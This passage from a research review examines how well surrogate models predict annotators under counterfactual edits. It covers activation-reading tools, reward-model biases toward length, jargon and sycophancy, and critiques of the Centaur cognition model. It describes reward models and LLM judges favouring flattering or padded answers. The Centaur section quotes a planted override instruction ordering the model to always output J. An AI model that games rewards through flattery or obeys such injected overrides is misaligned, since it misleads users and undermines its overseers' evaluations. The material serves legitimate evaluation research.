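Three filters then remove unsuitable claims. The first drops behaviours with only a vague cause. The second tests whether the result can be reproduced. An agent reads a description of the edit, writes its own version and runs it, and the claim is kept only if the result recurs. The third removes confounded edits, which changed more than one thing. The model that checks for these is not shown what effect the edit had. The second and third filters each removed about 10 per cent of the claims they examined. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained.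 Most of the losses came from the first filter and from balancing true and false claims.

The reproducibility filter partly substitutes for a paraphrase baseline, since an effect that depends on the exact wording of an edit is unlikely to recur when the edit is reworded. But the filters also select for behaviours that are easy to explain. Predictors scored a few points lower on the unfiltered claims.

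### Tools that read the model's activations

Claude Opus 4.8, the main predictor, read the original conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. Karvonen and colleagues scored these probabilities by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

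Other versions of the predictor could also call a tool up to five times to read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
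|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | .814 | .819 | .793 |
| Activation oracle as well | .810 | .810 | .784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | .808 | .812 | .654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | .812 | .809 | .746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B.

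The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included a causal link between the two for only 3 of 479 true claims.

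Sometimes the descriptions led Opus to the wrong cause. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's output mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus inferred that Gemma had picked a well-known name. Without the autoencoder, Opus had noticed the default and got the claim right.

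In a summary, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on activation-based tools are only "suggestive evidence". One of them argues in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that the test favours methods based on inputs and outputs, because every cause in it is something a person can edit. Activations may be more useful when a clean edit is hard to make, such as when asking whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. This is a fair defence of the tools in general, but it is weaker when they are used to explain an annotator's policy, because the features that matter there are mostly in the text and a tester can edit them.

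### Training a model on the results of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used such claims as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, using roughly 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively. The larger model generated the claims about itself by investigating its own behaviour, so its improvement can't have come from copying a stronger investigator.

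They then tested both models on planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, a user asked whether the writer of a forum post had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. Each model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and in half the cases it would. The percentages of correct predictions below are calculated from the published error rates.

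| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Training helped in all four cases, though by very different amounts. After training, the larger model still identified only 11 per cent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. On new claims from CHIVE, including claims based on conversations from a different source, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

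This does not necessarily mean that the models had learned to observe their own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. A surrogate that learns from enough edits may therefore predict an annotator as well as the annotator can predict itself, at least when both are small language models.

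### Adding a feature and taking it away

A prediction of "yes" or "no" doesn't show what the annotator's judgment depends on. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe this in words. The annotator in their tests is a reward model, though the next section treats reward models as surrogates. RewardExplainer takes two answers to the same question, one scored higher by the reward model, and proposes features that might explain the difference, such as "uses bullet points".

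A language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. He and colleagues first train the explainer on examples written by GPT-4o. They then train it further to prefer explanations that pass both tests over those that don't.

The evaluation used 300 new pairs of answers, with three proposed features for each. The table compares GPT-4o with a version of RewardExplainer built on the small model Qwen3-4B, and its figures are percentages of the proposed features.

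| Reward model | Explainer | Adding works | Removing works | Both work | Fits the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 46 | 44 | 36 | 75 |
| FsfairX | RewardExplainer | 65 | 59 | 48 | 92 |
| Skywork | GPT-4o | 50 | 44 | 35 | 79 |
| Skywork | RewardExplainer | 59 | 52 | 41 | 86 |
| RM-Mistral | GPT-4o | 49 | 47 | 38 | 77 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardExplainer | 56 | 53 | 43 | 87 |

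For the last column, a language model read one proposed feature and picked the answer that showed more of it. The figure is how often the reward model preferred the same answer. This test involves no editing, so a feature can score well just by correlating with whatever the reward model rewards.

Requiring an explanation to pass in both directions is a stricter test, partly because it catches side effects of editing. Suppose a feature has no effect on the score, but the editor also polishes every text while adding or removing it, which raises the score by half a point. Adding the feature then appears to raise the score every time. Removing it raises the score as well, so the explanation that the feature raises the score fails the test.

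The second is that a feature may matter only in combination with another. In the randomNum example, "max" raised the error rate from 17 to 87 per cent when paired with "min", but only from 3 to 7 per cent when paired with a neutral name. A tester who only removed features might have blamed "max" alone, and would have missed how much its effect depended on "min".

However, the pass mark is low because any change in the expected direction counts. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the features would pass both tests. That share may be lower in practice, since the published rates seem to count a feature as a failure if the editor couldn't change it. He et al. made some untargeted edits, but only to compare editing quality, so there is no paraphrase baseline for the scores.

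Adding and removing a feature can also both change the score as predicted, but for different reasons. One proposed feature was that the answer invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. Deleting this invitation from the better answer lowered its score by 0.3. In the worse answer, the editor replaced an irrelevant closing question about waves on the moon with the invitation, and the score rose by 2.5. Much of that gain may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

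### How far to trust a plausible explanation

On FsfairX, 92 per cent of RewardExplainer's features fitted the preferred answer, but only 48 per cent passed both edit tests. Some of the failures may be due to faulty edits. Even so, many explanations describe a real difference between two answers but have not been shown to describe what the reward model responds to.

People's impressions of an explanation are also a poor guide to the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was and found a correlation of 0.01 between the ratings and how well the explanations predicted those answers. The raters' scores correlated 0.39 with one another, so noise in the ratings doesn't fully explain the near-zero result.

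Karvonen and colleagues trained the Qwen models to explain their behaviour rather than make claims about single edits, but this did not reliably solve the problem. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which did better from the conversation alone. The explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report better results for simpler cases. They asked 18 language models to classify people described by a short list of features, for example as likely or unlikely to have heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answers for real cases that differed in at most two features. Seeing the first model's explanation raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. To allow for how much room there was to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the share of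 predictions that were wrong without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations corrected between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. These cases resemble Hoffman's short profiles. CHIVE's conversations, like most of the texts a safety rater has to label, are long and contain many possible causes.

Even in the simpler cases, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The principle was morally respectable, and nothing in the first answer contradicted it. An annotator can also state a convincing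 policy that is wrong.

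## Reward models compared with human raters on edited answers

He and colleagues treated a reward model as the annotator, but a reward model is itself a surrogate whose scores stand in for people's choices when developers train a chatbot.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which answer a person chose. The reward model reads a question *Q* and an answer *R* and returns a number, *W*(*Q*, *R*). The data never give the right number for an answer, so developers need a rule that links numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

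probability that *R*₁ beats *R*₂ = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*g*)), where *g* = *W*(*Q*, *R*₁) − *W*(*Q*, *R*₂)

If two answers have the same score, the model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.73, and a gap of two gives it 0.88. The loss on each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. With a gap of two points, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss.

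The comparisons used to train a reward model usually come from many people, but the model gives each answer a single score that doesn't depend on who is judging. If 70 per cent of the pool would choose *R*₁, the gap between the two answers' scores that minimises the average loss is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. The reward model therefore represents the pool rather than any individual rater. The gap would be the same whether 70 per cent of raters always chose *R*₁ or every rater chose it 70 per cent of the time.

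The formula doesn't account for why people chose an answer. If they choose accurate answers and accurate answers tend to be long, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Held-out pairs from the same source won't reveal this, for the reasons given in the first section.

### Five features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed people and models the same edited answers. They chose five features they suspected models of overvaluing: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers, one with more of the feature and one with less. GPT-4o wrote the original answers and edited them using Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method, so both answers in a pair are rewrites.

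The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. The models compared with them were four reward models, all trained on a public collection of comparisons from the company Skywork, and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) prompted to pick the better answer.

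Two measures summarise the results. For pair *i*, let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the model favours the answer with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h*ᵢ be the same for the majority of the three people. With *N* pairs:

skew = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ *m*ᵢ

miscalibration = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model picks the answer with more of the feature. People have a skew too, and a faithful surrogate should have about the same one. "Miscalibration" here means the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree, or one minus the match rate, rather than the usual mismatch between probabilities and frequencies. Both measures are needed because if people and a model each pick the flattering answer in 50 pairs out of 100, but never in the same pair, their skews are identical and the miscalibration is 100 per cent.

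### Where models and people parted

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, averaged over the five features. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 per cent of the time on structure.

The skews show different kinds of error. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7 per cent, so the models' preference was the opposite of people's. The reward models favoured the answer with more jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, which is close to indifference on average, while people chose it in 20.9 per cent. In the terms of the first section, jargon looks like a missed feature. The reward models favoured the structured answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people favoured it at nearly the same rate.

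The language models used as evaluators differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 per cent. With 100 pairs, that difference is too large to be due to chance. But the finding is about agreement in general, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

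Some of the edits changed more than their target. In the published example of vagueness, the specific answer is written in prose and the vague one is a series of short points with headings. Since the reward models strongly favoured structure, part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. The human raters saw the same headings and still chose the specific answer, so the models did mispredict them, but vagueness may be the wrong name for the feature responsible. In the appendix, the prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy and tells GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used the prompt as printed, the edits meant to remove structure targeted agreeable language instead.

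### How much three votes can show

The majority vote of three raters is a noisy label. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, so it can't fall below 66.7 per cent. The last column below shows how often all three raters agreed, calculated from that score.

| Feature | Pairs with a majority for one answer | Agreement score | Unanimous votes among them |
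|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | 57% |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | 42% |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 22% |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 16% |

On sycophancy and length, human raters were unanimous less often than three tossed coins would land the same way (25 per cent of the time), partly because some raters voted for a tie. The majority label for these pairs is therefore weak evidence of what the wider pool would choose.

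Suppose 60 per cent of the pool would choose the plain answer in every pair. A surrogate that always picked the plain answer would always match the pool's majority, but the majority of a random panel of three would disagree with it in 35 per cent of pairs. Much of the reward models' 40.6 per cent miscalibration on sycophancy may therefore be noise in the votes.

Noise can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness. If every pair divided the pool of raters in the same proportion, the unanimous votes would imply a split of about 65 to 35 on jargon and 83 to 17 on vagueness. A perfect surrogate would then disagree with the panel on about 28 per cent of jargon pairs and 8 per cent of vagueness pairs, but the reward models disagreed on more than 50 per cent of each. For structure, the same calculation gives 17 per cent, which is roughly the reward models' rate, so they copied people about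 as well as the test could have shown.

### From training data to scores

To find out where the errors came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was structured, it had won 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4 per cent.

They also measured how well the difference in a feature between two answers predicts which one wins. On the edited pairs, the average correlation over the five features was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. They conclude that reward models turn small imbalances in the training data into strong preferences.

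Jargon fits this account fairly well. In ordinary answers, technical terms probably come with detail and expertise, which people like, so jargon wins slightly more often than it loses. When an edit separates jargon from detail and expertise, people reject the jargon four times in five, while the reward models choose it about half the time, close to the rate in the training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes a related process for length and compliance (whether the answer does what the user asked), in which reward models memorise the training pairs that break the general pattern and apply the pattern to unfamiliar answers.

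Imbalances in the training data explain the models' preferences for the other features less well. Structure had the larger of the two imbalances just given, but it produced the least disagreement between the models and people. For length and vagueness, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the edited pairs, so a simple imbalance can't be why the models learned to favour them.

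The people in the test were also not the annotators whose choices trained the models. For four of the features, they were paid workers in the United States and Britain. The Skywork collection combines several datasets, including OffsetBias, which is meant to correct known biases in automatic judges. A reward model could predict its own annotators' choices accurately and still disagree with the people in the test. The comparison shows how well the models predict people in general, which matters for their use, but it is not a reliable test of whether they learned the policy behind their training labels.

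### Training on edited pairs

Edited pairs can separate two features that are correlated in natural data, during training as well as in a test. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They left the winning answer and the label unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them, in some cases adding a few hundred ordinary comparisons.

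Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between the models' skew and the people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Results differed greatly between features, as shown here in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
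| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples even though both come from the same pairs. Even so, 100 pairs are too few to tell whether the other three improvements are more than chance.

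The models may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, because GPT-4o made both the training edits and the test edits, following the same kind of instructions. Testing the models on edits by people, or by an unrelated language model, would show whether what they learned carries over. The team also did not compare the repair with the same amount of ordinary extra training. That control matters because, when He and colleagues repaired one reward model in a similar way, ordinary comparisons alone produced 4.6 of the 7.6 points it gained on a test of resistance to such tricks.

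### Crome

The repair just described needs a list of suspect features. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid this by specifying what should count instead. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to name the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. Crome then rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, and treats the better version as preferred by definition.

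A second kind of pair teaches the reward model what to ignore. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use, and labels them a tie. The cost of a tied pair is:

cost = −½ [ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first answer wins. The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.5, which means the two scores are equal. If the model gives points for length or polish alone, the scores move apart and the loss rises. Like the two-sided tests in the first section, this method pairs edits that should matter with changes that shouldn't. Every version of Crome with some kind of tied pair was more robust than the version without.

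One version of Crome, built on Google's Gemma-2-9B, averaged 87.8 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Accuracy rose from 74.7 to 87.1 per cent on safety questions and from 87.3 to 94.4 on reasoning. The model also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that keep an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. But across three base models and two ways of training, accuracy on ordinary chat fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

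### DynaCF

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to decide how much to trust each human choice, without new labels. Simple rules strip surface features from the winning answer, such as by removing headings and bullets, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the reward model scores the winning answer before and after the edit, which shows whether the winner's lead over the losing answer holds or shrinks.

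sensitivity = average change in the lead + penalty × share of edits that reverse the result

weight of the pair = 1 − sensitivity, but never less than 0.1

Suppose the winning answer scores 1.0 higher than the loser, but only 0.4 higher once its headings are removed. The lead has changed by 0.6, so the pair gets 0.4 of its normal weight. If the edited answer scores below the loser, the change exceeds 1.0 and the pair gets the minimum weight. The method recalculates the weights throughout training because a pair that looks harmless early on may become a source of shortcuts later. Fixing the weights before training produced a worse model than ordinary training did.

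The largest gains came on the hard part of a test called RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more impressive style. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for one built on Qwen3-8B. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to performing at chance. The smaller model's accuracy on easy pairs stayed at about 91 per cent.

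Liu and colleagues also added the edited pairs to the training data as extra comparisons. The smaller model's average over three tests fell from 74.9 to 74.4 per cent, or to 73.8 per cent when these pairs had more weight. The differences are small, but they suggest that imperfect edits do less harm when used to test a model than when used to train it.

### Raters' preferences and designers' preferences

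All three repairs depend on someone's view of which features should count. A developer may have good reason to overrule the raters. If people enjoy flattery, a reward model that copies them will train a flattering chatbot, which many developers don't want. But a model repaired for that reason is less of a surrogate for the raters, and a higher score on the designers' own test isn't evidence that it predicts their judgments better.

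The conflict is clearest in the structure pairs. People chose the structured answer about nine times in ten, and so did the untreated reward models. The repair then trained the models to treat an answer with added structure as the losing one. Their skew toward structure fell by ten points, moving away from that of the human raters, and their disagreement with the raters rose, though the rise may be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection of a bias that was already conservative. The cause is the training labels, which marked the losing answer as still losing after GPT-4o had turned it into a list. No raters checked this, and given how much people liked lists, some of the rewritten answers might have won.

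Preferences for a feature can also depend on the question, which a blanket rule against the feature doesn't account for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, edited answers scored by a newer Skywork reward model and found that adding a list raised the score by 2.30 on requests for everyday how-to guides, but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of questions. A cook following a recipe may well want numbered steps. They also found that, on questions about politics, the model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, a feature few designers would have thought to list. They used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge what people dislike, though few readers would disagree with it about the spacing.

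*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found clear improvements on jargon and vagueness, but only the jargon result is good evidence that the models became more faithful to outside raters. The three judges of vagueness were members of the research team, because the questions needed expertise. They were well qualified, but the training had pushed the models towards the team's view of vagueness, and the test then measured agreement with the team.

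Crome and DynaCF provide less direct evidence about human raters. Crome took its original comparisons from UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the preferences, and used language models to write and check its edits. DynaCF starts from human choices, but no person judged the stripped answers. If raters actually prefer headings, DynaCF discounts the pairs that would teach a reward model that preference. Both methods succeed on tests with fixed right answers, so they are promising ways to build a better judge, but it remains unclear whether they model the raters more accurately.

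Attempts to correct a bias in reward models can also go too far by their designers' own standard. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one that was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An old model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they more often scored the wrong answer above the correct one.

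To make a reward model more faithful to raters' preferences, researchers could ask raters to judge the edited pairs, then train on whatever labels they gave. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per judgement, so three judgements on each of 1,000 pairs would cost $3,000. The test pairs should include cases where raters want more of the feature and cases where they want less. *BiasReducer* (2026) provides half of such a test: 1,000 real comparisons in which people rejected the longer answer although it had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured the shorter answer would get all of them right, so the test also needs a matching set in which people chose the longer one.

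### Pools that disagree

Testing against human raters still requires choosing which raters to ask. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven collections of comparisons for features that predict which answer wins. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning associated with each feature, in percentage points, after allowing for length.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change |
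|---|---|---|
| LMArena (the former Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 |

Annotators for HH-RLHF and for another collection, PRISM, tended to rate informal answers lower. Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations in unedited answers, so they don't prove that any of the features influenced the raters. The collections also differ in their questions and in how the answers were produced. But developers commonly merge them, and may then be fitting one score to groups with opposite preferences.

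When raters disagree about a feature, an edit test against their pooled choices can give a misleading pass. Suppose half the raters always choose the answer with headings and half always choose the one without. A reward model fitted to all of them should score the two answers equally, matching the pool's 50 per cent split. The model would pass, and headings would appear not to matter, even though they decide every rater's choice. In one dataset with several comparisons per person, Movva and colleagues predicted new choices better by giving each annotator their own weights for some of the features.

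## Centaur: removing and replacing the instructions of psychology experiments

Centaur is a language model meant to stand in for people in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words, whereas a reward model stands in for a pool of people on one kind of judgement. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Centaur to predict what a participant will do next. The participants play games, memorise letters and choose between gambles rather than annotate, but Centaur is still a surrogate for them, so the same doubt about held-out accuracy applies.

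### Ten million choices

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The team turned each participant's session into one long text that starts with the instructions and then lists, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and often what they won. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the key presses.

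The score is the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices, the same kind of loss that trains a reward model. Lower scores are better. Assigning equal probability to two options scores 0.69, and to three options 1.10. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with models that psychologists build for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
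| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options with unknown payoffs | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The other rows come from experiments outside the training data. The second used magic carpets in a task that appeared in the training data only with spaceships. The third extended a two-option task to three options.

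The questions in the last row were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. Guessing evenly among five answers gives a score of 1.61. If the experiment kept that format and the score covers only those answers, Centaur did better than Llama but no better than guessing.

In all four tests, Centaur predicted each choice after reading the participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also ran it through three experiments by feeding its own choices back to it. In one, where participants choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In another, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among people.

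### What past choices give away

Suppose people in a two-option task repeat their previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A model that used only this tendency would score 0.50, which is similar to the scores in the table. The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, while Centaur could infer an individual's habits from the choices in the prompt.

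Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested how much of Centaur's success comes from patterns in people's past choices. Using four experiments, they separated the past choices from the information about the task. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models when the prompt contained no task, and it underperformed on other tasks when the past choices were missing. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from how people's choices depend on their earlier ones.

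People's past choices influence their next one, so a good surrogate should use them. But past choices are also correlated with everything else that influences the next choice. For example, someone who keeps choosing the left-hand option has probably found that it pays better. A surrogate can therefore predict the next choice from earlier ones without using the payoffs, just as the weapons surrogate in the first section could ignore instructions.

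An experimenter can break the correlation by switching the payoffs partway through. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur as a participant in a task with such a switch, and in some runs it never adapted its choices. They also gave it the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not been trained on this test. It more often stuck to outdated rules and abandoned correct ones than people do.

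These results are some of the strongest evidence against Centaur, because psychologists have records of how people behave in the same tasks. They also show that a model can predict people's choices well but behave poorly when it has to generate the choices itself. If the prompt includes a participant's real choices, a model that has missed the reversal can still predict later ones by following the participant's switch. It has no switch to follow when it generates the choices. The two teams disagree about the two-option task, however. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people, while Namazova and colleagues found that it struggled to reproduce the way people's exploration depends on the number of choices left.

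One of Binz and colleagues' own analyses suggests that past choices are not always needed. Participants chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. The team first tried a rule proposed by another language model, DeepSeek-R1: pick the product with more positive ratings, and let the most reliable expert break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of these, the participant had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert.

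A formula that blended the two considerations fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did. The formula uses only the ratings, so Centaur could not have gained much in this experiment from patterns in the order of choices. However, the team fitted the formula separately to each participant, so it could account for some of the same individual habits as Centaur.

### An order to press J

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts for four experiments in three ways and checked how well Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices. In one experiment, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it. They have to use the points they win to learn which trees grow best in each garden.

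| Condition | What Centaur read | Result over the four experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction free | The trials without the instructions | Better than the cognitive models on four, better than Llama on two |
| Misleading instruction | The trials, preceded by an order always to choose J | Better than the cognitive models on four, better than Llama on two |
| Context free | Only the sequence of choices | Better than the cognitive models on two |

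The misleading instruction was to output J whatever the surrounding text, and to put this rule above all others. A model that followed it would have predicted the participants' choices badly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They add that Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts than with any altered version, so the missing text had some effect.

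Beating the cognitive models is a weak test in these experiments, because Liu and Ding chose the four on which Centaur had done best, which are also the four where it led the cognitive models by the most. The table gives the published scores for the original prompts, which Oh and Gobet (2026) collect in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*.

| Experiment | Even guessing | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur |
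|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among options with related payoffs | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Judging a quantity from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Planting trees | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Learning several related tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The cognitive model does worse than random guessing on the tree-planting task and only slightly better on the last task. Centaur could therefore lose most of its accuracy under an altered prompt and still beat the cognitive model. Llama is a harder baseline, and Centaur kept its lead over it on only two of the four experiments.

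Removing the instructions also leaves plenty of clues to the task. In the example that Liu and Ding print, the participant presses J, gets no points and learns that accepting the tree would have earned 50. A reader can work out from this what J means and what the points are for. The misleading order was meant to prevent such inferences, but the transcript after it shows a participant who often presses I, which is evidence that they ignore the order. Centaur is supposed to predict what this participant does, so following the order by predicting J every time would have been wrong.

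A fairer test would use only Centaur's prediction of the first choice, before the transcript has contradicted the instruction, or would have Centaur continue a transcript in which every choice so far was J. If Centaur then predicted I whenever the tree looked promising, its predictions would go against an instruction that the participant had apparently been following.

### Hiding what the participants saw

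Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. These had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Centaur has 70 billion. They then divided the prompt more finely than the earlier studies. Xie and Zhu had treated everything except the past choices as a single block of task information, which Oh and Gobet split into instructions, stimuli (what the participant sees) and feedback (what happens after a choice).

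The researchers could then hide the content of a trial while keeping its form. In one experiment, a typical trial states that the participant sees a small white triangle, presses R and learns that the correct category is R. In the masked version, the triangle becomes "a shape" and the feedback becomes equally vague. The key press and the order of the statements stay the same, but the instructions are reduced to a list of the permitted keys. A model that had learned only to find the key presses and continue the pattern should do about as well on the masked version as on the original.

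They measured what remained by comparing each score with even guessing among *k* options:

retention = (ln *k* − score with the altered prompt) ÷ (ln *k* − score with the full prompt)

Retention is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The last column below shows what the averages would mean for a two-option task on which a model scores 0.44 with the full prompt.

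| What the models read | Average retention | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Past choices and the permitted keys | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Removing the instructions lowered the models' performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but masking the content eliminated almost all of it. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7 per cent of the loss to masking. In the abstract they call this 75.7 per cent of "learned information", but the figure is a share of the whole fall from 1.00 to −0.26, which continues past the point where the models had no learned information left.

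The three studies differ in scope as well as method.

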